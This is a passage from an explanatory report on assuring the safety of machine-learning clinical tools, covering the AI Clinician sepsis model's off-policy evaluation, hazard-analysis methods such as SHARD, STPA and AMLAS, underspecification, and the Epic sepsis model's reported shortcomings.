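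If doctors could tell the two kinds of patient apart, they could give extra fluid only to the first, and 18 more patients per 1,000 would survive instead of eight. Even an imperfect test would help. If an examination identified 80% of the vulnerable patients and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, withholding extra fluid from everyone flagged would save about 14 more patients per 1,000 than giving no extra fluid at all.

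The right policy for the state also depends on the mix of patients. Once the vulnerable group exceeds one in six, giving fluid to everyone does more harm than good. A hospital with many heart patients could therefore lose lives by following a policy that saves them elsewhere, even though its patients are recorded as being in the same state.

These percentages are invented, but real patients with sepsis differ in this way to some extent. Yoon and Shah (2026), in *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling*, write that researchers have found reproducible subtypes of sepsis with different outcomes and possibly different responses to treatment. They caution that the best definition of these subtypes may depend on the population and purpose.

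### Testing a policy on patients who received something else

Developers need some idea of how well a policy works before they let it near a patient. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from the records of patients treated under a different policy, in this case their doctors'. The AI Clinician team used a method called weighted importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. For each state, estimate how often doctors chose each action.
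2. For each step of a patient's stay, take the action the patient received. Divide the probability that the new policy would choose it by the probability that doctors would.
3. Multiply these ratios together to get the patient's weight.
4. Average the patients' outcomes using those weights.

Patients get a large weight if their doctors did what the new policy recommends, and a small one otherwise. If the policy allows only one action in each state, a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. The team avoided this by evaluating the AI Clinician as if it followed its recommendation 99% of the time and chose among the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. Even so, if doctors chose the two actions equally often, a disagreement leaves a patient with about 1/2,400 of the weight that agreement would have given.

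In the 128 test hospitals, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's, on a scale from −100 to +100. Ignoring the discount, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, while 16.4% of those patients died in hospital. An improvement of that size from changing the doses of two existing treatments would be astonishing, particularly as the 2018 paper notes that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce deaths with new sepsis treatments had failed.

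Off-policy evaluation uses the same recorded states as training, so it lacks any information that training lacked. For example, suppose that without extra fluid, 80% of the first kind of patient survive and 60% of the vulnerable kind. Doctors examine all 1,000 patients, give fluid to the 900 who will benefit and withhold it from the 100 who won't. Survival is then 82% among those who received fluid, 60% among those who did not, and 79.8% overall.

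The estimated survival under a policy of giving fluid to everyone is 82%, because only the 900 patients who received fluid were treated as the policy recommends, so they get all the weight. The policy therefore appears to beat the doctors by 2.2 points. But it would also give fluid to the 100 vulnerable patients, half of whom would die, and overall survival would fall to 78.8%, one point below what the doctors achieved. The doctors did better because they used an examination that the data do not contain. A million more records without that examination would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

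Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding, which means that something outside the data influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the data include every such factor, so clinicians have to judge whether anything important is missing.

Testing a model on what doctors already do cannot detect the problem either, even when its predictions match the outcomes closely. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient stays using their model's probabilities and the doctors' policy. The model predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, and 22.5% did. In the fluid example, a model would reproduce the doctors' 79.8% exactly and still be wrong about what happens when everyone gets fluid.

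### What critics found in the evaluation

Jeter and colleagues noticed in the 2018 paper's results that a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors, scored higher than the doctors for most of the paper's 500 models. Gottesman and colleagues found the same thing with a similar method on similar data. These scores are suspect because the patients who match a policy of no treatment are those who never needed any, and most of them survive.

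Komorowski and colleagues gave this explanation too, but denied that the same bias had inflated the AI Clinician's score. They argued that if it had, the system would mostly recommend giving nothing, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors use. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

That rules out the crudest version of the criticism, but it doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were otherwise like those whose treatment didn't. In the other 237 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received the recommended treatment. A doctor would learn something from the software where its policy differs from the clinicians' policy, but Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that one can infer little about which was right in those cases.

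Gottesman and colleagues measured how little data such an evaluation can rest on. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even under a policy that always picked the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. These policies were stricter than the AI Clinician's softened one, but readers of any off-policy evaluation should still ask how many patients had a weight above zero.

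They also saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an alternative that hardly any of them had received. The AI Clinician's rule against rare actions helps to prevent this. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could get a misleadingly high score, because the patients who died under treatment would drop out of the calculation. The paper does not use off-policy evaluation.

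As a second kind of evidence, the AI Clinician's developers reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference grew. Wighton's news article for Imperial College, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, repeated this finding and added that the system had matched or beaten doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against dose differences for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and got similar U-shaped curves. Sicker patients receive bigger doses and die more often, so large differences from almost any modest recommendation go with more deaths. The graph in the 2018 paper also averaged each patient's differences over the whole stay. As the developers pointed out, a patient who received a litre too much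 and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

From 500 models, the team kept the one whose score had the highest lower confidence limit on the Boston validation data. With that many candidates, some will score well by luck. Testing the chosen model at other hospitals protects well against luck but not against confounding, because doctors at those hospitals also examined their patients.

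*Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that the ranking of methods could change with the measure of success and the design of the decision process. In some cases, random policies did better than learned ones. Rankings can also depend on assumptions about actions missing from the data. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared simple fluid policies using an organ-failure score, where lower is better. A standard estimate was 66.3 for always giving fluid and 67.2 for never giving it, too close to separate. After allowing for the missing actions, the estimates were 62.1 and 68.6, and the confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

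Other teams test policies on simulated patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) argues that neither importance sampling nor simulation is enough on its own, because importance sampling becomes unreliable when a policy departs from what clinicians do, and a simulation is only as good as its model of the patient. It treats agreement between the two as stronger evidence than either alone. That seems right for errors that come from small samples or a poor choice of model, but if both methods use the same incomplete records, they can agree and both be wrong.

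A simulator is more useful for testing the evaluation methods, because researchers can compare each estimate of a policy's value with the true value. With real patients, the closest equivalent to that comparison is a trial. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a sepsis simulator for this purpose, with 2,880 patient states but only 1,440 distinguishable observations, so each observation corresponded to two states on average.

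### From records to the bedside

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They planned to test it with real-time data. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* summarises the first such study, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The software was to run in "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts, with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty, so that researchers could compare them with the doctors' decisions.

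The second study would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units to find out whether it can run in a working unit. Only a later randomised trial would test whether patients do better. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a planned enrolment of 64, and a 2026 copy of the entry still shows the study as not yet enrolling. Neither record gives results. Intensive-care doctors have also tried the system in a simulation, which a later section covers.

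The entry criteria for the bedside study fill some of the gaps in the data. Patients must be "for full escalation", meaning nobody has decided to limit their treatment. Staff can ask about this, whereas the developers had to guess it from the pattern of vasopressor doses. The study also involves only doctors, although nurses make many of the adjustments, and the investigators plan separate studies with nurses.

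Much of the important treatment for sepsis happens before a patient reaches intensive care. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, used the AI Clinician as a test case to examine whether emergency departments collect enough data to inform such a model.

There are good reasons to doubt it. Even among intensive-care units, the AI Clinician's developers had to exclude 331 of the 459 in their test database because of how those units recorded treatment. An emergency patient may have had only one set of vital signs taken and have no blood results yet. The software assigns each patient to the closest of 750 states, so once someone has filled in the missing values, it will assign this patient to a state too and recommend a dose. Emergency patients are also a different mix,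 so the average effect of fluid within that state may differ, as in the example of the vulnerable group.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The AI Clinician's reward is incomplete, but it is based on survival, which patients want. A well-known failure from 2019 involved a commercial algorithm whose target measured the wrong thing. American health systems were using it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict how much each patient would cost.

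*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because of poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score from the algorithm. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

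The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the result on its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this change reduced the researchers' measure of bias by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company about the algorithm. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring the healthcare organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from decision-support tools.

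The researchers could find this error, and largely correct it, because the records also listed patients' chronic illnesses, which they could compare with cost. The AI Clinician's developers have no similar data to check against when nobody wrote down an examination.

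## Finding the hazardous situations the specification leaves out

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival, so the software can learn to avoid a dangerous dose only if enough patients in the records received it and did badly. In a *hazard analysis*, safety engineers instead start with the ways a patient could come to harm, work back to what the software would have to do to contribute, and write requirements to prevent it. Developers then retrain or restrict the system to meet those requirements.

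Doing this does not require knowing the best dose for every patient. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that developers cannot list the correct output for every input except in trivial applications, so safety requirements have to be constraints on what the model does. Doctors who disagree about how much fluid a patient needs may still agree that it is wrong to give nothing to someone whose blood pressure has collapsed. In the notation of the first section, they can remove outputs from B(w) without agreeing on the whole of A(w).

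### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm that happens when nothing has broken. A function may simply not be good enough for the situation, or someone may misuse it in a way its makers could have foreseen. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a sepsis dosing adviser, the four groups might contain cases like these:

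| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The record is complete and the software recommends doses that most doctors would accept | The patient's blood pressure is very low and the software recommends no treatment |
| Unknown | The patient has a combination of illnesses that nobody considered, and the recommendation happens to be sound | The patient has a combination of illnesses that nobody considered, and the recommendation is harmful |

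Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They use analysis and testing to find unknown hazards, which they can then address by changing the system or narrowing its use. They can't count the unknown hazards that remain, so they have to argue from indirect evidence that there are few. Burton notes that tests of the whole system can reveal unknown unsafe conditions, but that the complexity of the setting limits how much confidence developers can take from tests that find none.

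The scheme suits cars better than medicine. Engineers rarely argue about whether hitting a pedestrian is hazardous, but intensive-care doctors disagree about how low a patient's blood pressure can safely go. A sepsis team can therefore know all about a scenario and still disagree about whether to classify it as hazardous.

### From the ward back to the model

Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, carried out the whole procedure on a model that closely resembles the AI Clinician. This model learned from the same Boston records, with similar actions and time steps, but used a neural network.

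Jia first mapped sepsis care as a workflow, from screening the patient to the nurse giving the drug. A team of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then examined the delivery of vasopressors using SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Its guidewords help people imagine how a step could go wrong: someone might omit it, do it when it isn't needed, do it early or late, or get a value wrong. The team identified six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose, and a delay. They skipped "early" because a guideword is only useful where clinicians agree on what would count as a mistake, and clinicians are still studying whether to start vasopressors sooner.

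Jia followed up the sudden change of dose. The body clears half a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure plunge, and a sharp increase can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Working backwards through the workflow, the team found 19 possible causes. Many did not involve machine learning, such as a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation or test results from the wrong patient. Five lay in the model's inputs, reward, loss function (which training minimises), settings and training data.

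Each of those five causes led to a requirement, and all five requirements supported a main one, that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". To test this, Jia counted the patients whose vasopressor dose would change by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next, the kind of abrupt change that Burton and colleagues had feared. Clinicians had made such a change for 60 of the 2,160 test patients (3%), while the original model would have made one for 756 (35%).

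Jia then gave the model a new input, the change from the previous dose, and penalized it during training for recommending a jump of more than 0.75. After retraining, the number of patients with a large change fell to 170 (8%).

Jia judged that the model now met the requirement. But "close" sets no limit, and 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. A testable requirement would have named a figure in advance. The threshold also allows some large dose changes. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, and only a change between none and the highest exceeds 0.75. A drop from the highest level (typically 0.786) to the lowest dose above zero (0.04) is a change of 0.746, so it counts as acceptable even though it cuts the dose by about 95%.

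Retraining the model for safety also lowered its score on its own reward measure. Jia scored every policy on the same reward and estimated a value of 7.16 for the clinicians, 10.9 for the original model and 8.07 for the retrained one. Retraining therefore removed about three-quarters of the model's estimated advantage over clinicians, though it is hard to know from such estimates how much of that advantage was real.

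### AMLAS and the guidance for healthcare

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York's method for building this kind of work into development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the process into six stages:

1. Safety scoping: developers describe the machine-learning component and its setting, and decide which of the whole system's safety requirements it has to meet.
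2. Safety requirements: they translate these into terms that an engineer can build to, such as a maximum rate of missed cases.
3. Data management: they specify and collect data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough for the requirements.
4. Model learning: they train candidate models and test them internally.
5. Model verification: testers check the chosen model against every safety requirement.
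6. Model deployment: developers integrate the model into the wider system and test it in realistic operating scenarios.

Each stage contributes part of the safety case. After a failure at one stage, developers may have to return to an earlier one or even change the requirements.

Developers need a list of the whole system's safety requirements before they can begin AMLAS. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, note that AMLAS assumes this list is correct and leaves the evidence for it to the overall safety case. A team could therefore carry out all six stages perfectly and still miss a hazard that nobody had identified beforehand.

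NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in 2023, emphasises that earlier step. NHS Digital advises manufacturers to look for hazards in the technology, staff behaviour and the flow of information, using SHARD or one of several other techniques. It warns that engineers and safety specialists alone are unlikely to find the right hazards in good time, and wants health professionals to help describe the clinical pathway, write the requirements, appraise the data and test the finished system. It also warns that a model with high overall accuracy may do badly on rare conditions.

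The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* suggests using interviews and simulations both to discover requirements and to check them with the people affected. Its example is an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care, which has requirements that a developer could not find in a set of patient records. Staff have to keep up the skills they would need if the pump failed, and they need a manual override and alerts that show what the pump is doing without overwhelming them.

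*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with two companies, one whose software reads mammograms and one whose software predicts which patients will need emergency care. Both accepted the idea of starting from hazards in the whole system, but in practice they judged safety mostly by performance measures, and neither had explicitly derived its model's requirements from those hazards. The mammogram company said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety, because a more accurate decision is a safer one. That is true on average, but an average can improve while one group of patients does worse. Two companies are too few to show how common this practice was.

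York's engineers designed AMLAS for models that learn from labelled examples, and Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning. The main difference is that developers usually have to judge safety over a sequence of actions. Giving no vasopressor may be fine after a gradual reduction and dangerous straight after a high dose. They also describe two ways to build a safety requirement into training. Let r be the ordinary reward at each step and c the cost of an unsafe action. Developers can subtract a penalty:

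maximise E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ)]

or they can set a limit on the total cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

With a penalty, developers choose how much to penalize an unsafe action, λ, and find out after training how many the system still takes. If they set a limit instead, they choose the amount of unsafe action they will tolerate, d, and the algorithm adjusts λ until the system complies. The limit is closer to how people write safety requirements, but it applies only on average and depends on how well the developers can estimate the amount of unsafe action.

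### Four hazardous scenarios for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. With no agreed standard for treating sepsis and no realistic simulator in which to explore safety limits, they used expert opinion and earlier research to define four scenarios in which a patient was probably getting far too little or far too much of one of the two treatments.

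The scenarios use mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure, both in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. The data contained 984,269 decision points.

| Patient's condition in the record | Choice that counts as unsafe | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
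|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and no more than 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | The highest level of vasopressor (over 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less and venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure of at least 75, venous pressure of at least 15, and over 10 litres more fluid in than out | The highest level of fluid (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

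Clinicians made an unsafe choice at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2% of the total. (The last column adds up to slightly more, presumably because some choices fit two scenarios.) Given the same records, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe choices (2.0%). It did better than the clinicians in three of the scenarios, across a range of blood pressure thresholds. The difference was not statistically significant for patients with low arterial and venous pressure, the rarest group. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, but decisions about the same patient usually aren't, so the other differences are probably less certain than they look.

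The team then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points wherever a clinician in the training data had made one of the unsafe choices, and retrained the system. They chose 30 by trial and error, as a penalty just large enough to change the policy. The retrained system made 18,929 unsafe choices (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to treat low blood pressure that the original system would have left untreated.

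### How much safer was the retrained system?

More than half of that 12% reduction came from the original system. Retraining removed 1,150 of that system's 20,079 unsafe choices, or about 6%, and left 18,929 that break the team's own rules.

A penalty makes an unsafe choice less attractive without ruling it out. In the original reward, survival is worth 200 points more than death. If the retrained system kept that scale, a 30-point penalty would equal a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, and the software would probably still choose an unsafe action when it estimated a larger survival benefit. Grouping patients into states, as the original AI Clinician does, would weaken the penalty. If only a fifth of the untreated patients in a state had dangerously low blood pressure, the average penalty for giving no treatment in that state would be 6 points, or 3 percentage points of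 survival.

Developers could instead block the unsafe actions whenever a patient's record meets the conditions. That would bring the count to zero, but the system would then force treatment on every patient with a low reading, even if the sensor was faulty or the patient had a good reason to go untreated. Where experts can't agree on the exceptions, it seems better for the software to withhold its recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

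Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy. The medians were 0 for the clinicians, 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained one. The researchers expected the drop from 99.5 to 90 because the new reward deducts points that the old one didn't. If retraining had no effect on survival and one patient in three received a single penalised choice, the value would still fall by 10 points. The drop therefore can't be used to estimate how many deaths, if any, the new safety rules would cause. Estimating that requires scoring both systems on the same reward, as in Jia's comparison.

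The team stressed that the retrained system still scored far above the clinicians, even with a harsher reward. They concluded that the usual trade-off between performance and safety was "not really apparent here", but Jia's figures suggest that the related model did have one. The scores are also not credible as estimates of survival. On the original scale, a score of 99.5 would mean that nearly all patients live, and the clinicians' score of 0 would mean that half of their patients die.

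Doctors dispute the thresholds too. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that low and high blood pressure have no clear definitions. They also call central venous pressure a poor measure of how much fluid a patient has, though it is the closest one in the data. A patient whose blood pressure stays at 58, below the usual target of 65, for hours without treatment falls outside all four scenarios.

Clinicians may also have had good reasons for some of the choices that count as unsafe. When arterial pressure was below 55, they gave little or no treatment more than half the time. The team trained further models to identify these patients and found that they tended to be less sick by other measures, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for example after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. Some dying patients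 probably remained in the data despite the team's efforts to exclude them, which would have inflated the clinicians' count of unsafe choices and distorted what the software learned.

The team replies that they tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited their treatment, so most of the remaining unsafe choices should be due to time pressure, lack of resources or other unrecorded factors. They accept that the four scenarios may look arbitrary, but say that expert clinicians refined them over several rounds and that the available data limited the options. They describe the approach as necessary but not sufficient, and expect developers to add scenarios and adjust the penalties over time.

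The restriction to available data seems the most serious of these problems. Suppose a patient's record shows 9 litres more fluid in than out, but an ambulance crew gave another 2 litres that nobody entered. The patient is over the 10-litre limit, but the rule doesn't apply, so the software loses no points for recommending more. Among the hazards still to be added, the team lists giving rapid fluid to patients whose records explicitly list heart failure. Adding this hazard wouldn't protect patients with undiagnosed heart failure. Staff may well think of such hazards when they map the care process, but developers can't base a penalty on data the software doesn't receive.

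### Hazards in how people and software work together

Festor and colleagues examined only the software's choices. Three analyses from 2026 found hazards in how people and software work together, and some of these hazards could arise even when every component works as intended.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues studied MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. They mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, and wrote 19 requirements. They then applied SHARD to each step, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the actions of radiographers and patients. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as failures to control a system adequately, not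 as chains of broken parts. Analysts look for ordinary actions that become dangerous when someone takes them too early, too late, for the wrong length of time or not at all.

One original requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in less than a second. The team realised that a robot could meet this requirement and still be dangerous if it moved before the patient was ready. They rewrote the requirement so that the robot must first confirm that it has started up properly, that the patient's posture is valid and that the patient is ready. The one-second limit applies only after these checks. They also added seven requirements, including a pause after each change of posture and a fresh check after any interruption. The team has tested the prototype on a mannequin and a colleague, so it's too early to say whether the new requirements prevent harm.

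Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to software that helps clinicians reach a diagnosis. They identified 12 unsafe actions and 22 ways they could arise. In one, the software gives a technically correct explanation and the clinician misreads it. They excluded faulty data and algorithm errors, so a team that chose a different scope would produce a rather different list for the same product. They acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness.

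*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a careful analysis can miss. Experts had already examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, which plans radiotherapy automatically, twice, and had listed 68 possible failures for one type of treatment plan and 290 for the contouring and planning workflow. Physicists, engineers and software developers then prompted four large language models for failures the experts had overlooked. The models produced 190 suggestions. After removing duplicates and irrelevant ideas, Nair and colleagues kept 79 that were not on the earlier lists.

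The team scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three numbers. The average was 36, but three failures scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three concerned who was responsible for checking. The highest-scoring failure (8 × 5 × 9 = 360) was that staff would skip the manual check because they assumed that the software or a colleague had already done it.

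The experts had already listed missed checks but attributed them to too much trust in the software, so some of the 79 are more specific versions of known failures. The added detail is still useful, because warning staff not to trust the software won't help if each of them thinks somebody else is checking. Two groups of users in South Africa told the team that their physicists already check the plans, but agreed that staff could become complacent if nobody was clearly responsible for checking.

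## What training and test data can show about unseen situations

A hazard analysis gives developers a list of dangerous situations. They then need to know what the software does in those situations and in dangerous ones missing from the list. Most of the evidence comes from the data used to train and test the system.

### Why examples are a partial specification

A rule applies to cases that nobody has seen yet. For example, a rule could forbid a sepsis dosing adviser from ever recommending withholding all treatment when a patient's mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. A training set specifies the desired output only for the records in it, and the learning algorithm determines the output for all other cases in ways that the developers didn't choose. The AI Clinician's records provide even less guidance, because they contain doctors' doses and patients' outcomes but no correct doses.

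Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, considered software for cars, where nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian. They argued that a training set is always incomplete and may not be representative. Even a representative set contains few dangerous cases if those cases are rare. A good fit to the training examples doesn't verify anything either, because the algorithm is designed to produce that fit. They calculated that developers without a specification can use only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard.

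Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, distinguish all the data that the environment could produce, such as every possible scan of a tumour, from the small subset that a developer owns. Developers train the model on that subset and hope that it will behave acceptably on a much larger set, whose members they can't list. A program that had memorised the developer's scans would be perfect on them but could fail often on others.

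Salay and Czarnecki propose a remedy in two parts. Developers should write down as much of the required behaviour as they can, in the form

for every input I: if I satisfies *pre*, then I and the model's output F(I) together satisfy *post*.

In the blood pressure rule, *pre* is a reading below 55 and *post* is that the software recommends some treatment. Unlike a complete specification, which permits exactly one output for each input, a partial one can permit several. Developers can also list changes to the input that should not affect the output, such as moving a pedestrian to another part of the picture.

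The other part is a specification for the data. The examples have to cover the range of possible inputs, with more of them where a mistake would be more dangerous. Developers then check the data they have collected against these requirements. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, describe this as a common way to make up for some of the missing design specification. For a sepsis dosing adviser, a team might require:

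- a minimum number of different patients in each hazardous scenario
- records just above and just below each blood pressure limit
- patients from hospitals that record fluids in different ways
- patients with each important measurement missing

Weighting by danger matters because training and testing usually reward average performance. In the sepsis safety study described in the previous section, the rarest scenario (low arterial and low venous pressure) made up 661 of 984,269 decision points, or 0.067%. A model that was always wrong in that scenario and right everywhere else would be 99.93% accurate. Adding more such patients to the training set helps, but it makes the scenario look more common than it is, so developers have to correct the model's probabilities.

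Data requirements have a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. A standing pedestrian can be defined as something with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but then someone has to define a leg in terms of pixels. In medicine, a team could require that the data include 1,000 patients who already have too much fluid, but could check this only if someone had examined those patients and recorded the result. The requirement is still useful, because the team can learn from it what to start recording.

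### Many models fit the same data

In machine learning, many different models can fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in situations the data don't cover. This problem is called *underspecification*. It is similar to the equation x + y = 10, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, defined it in terms of a model's average error. Let P be the distribution that supplies both the training and the test examples. The average error of a model f is

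R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for a mistake. Let F be the set of models that the training procedure could return, and F* the subset whose error is within some small amount ε of the lowest possible:

F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ min R_P + ε }

If F* has many members, the procedure is underspecified, and more test data from P won't show which member to prefer. This matters when a hospital's patients come from another distribution, Q, on which some members of F* do much worse than others. Something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting values, then affects which patients get wrong answers.

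Underspecification differs from the flaw in the pneumonia model that ranked asthmatic patients as low-risk. The recorded outcomes supported that wrong ranking, so retraining the model would probably have reproduced the flaw. With underspecification, F* may contain a sound model, but the training procedure does not favour it over the other models in F*.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for the effect by training the same model several times, changing little except the random starting values, and comparing the copies on unfamiliar data. One experiment used software that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The ten copies performed similarly on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated (their risk estimates matched how often patients had the disease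 about equally closely) on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one.

Another experiment compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier across skin types. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall. For one of the darker types, with 798 images, chance alone would produce this much variation only about 3% of the time. But the researchers tested four skin types, and there is about an 11% chance that at least one would look this unusual by luck, so this is weak evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.

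Their experiment most relevant to sepsis used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones when staff are worried about a patient. A model can therefore learn from the timing of a test as well as its result, and timing depends on how each hospital works. The team trained 15 versions of the model, using five random starting points for each of three network designs. On ordinary test data, the versions scored similarly, from 34.6 to 36.6 on the main measure.

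The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The copies' scores fell and varied more. The researchers compared two copies that differed only in their random starting values and found that one was far more sensitive to the changes. Both copies changed some of their decisions about who was at risk, but mostly at different points in patients' stays.

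These experiments show that the effect exists but don't measure how many patients it harms. D'Amour and colleagues think they underestimated the effect because they varied little about the training. The models are old, but the argument applies to any procedure that chooses a model only by its score on data that resembles its training data.

Developers can reduce underspecification by adding requirements that separate the members of F*. In a preliminary test, the team retrained the kidney model without the time of day, and it scored just as well on ordinary data, whereas the limit on sudden dose changes in the previous section lowered a sepsis model's score. But someone had to suspect that time of day was a problem before adding this requirement. Time of day can also be medically relevant, since kidney function varies over the day.

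### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals, also supplies a model that warns staff about sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

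That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It identified only 183 sepsis cases (7%) in which clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time, which are the cases where an alert would help most.

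In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. It did this fairly well, but hospitals wanted it to do a different task. No amount of test data labelled the same way would have exposed the difference.

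Epic replied that hospitals should choose the alert threshold to suit the user. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses, to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce alerts, but the model would then miss more than 67% of cases. The AUC would stay the same because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

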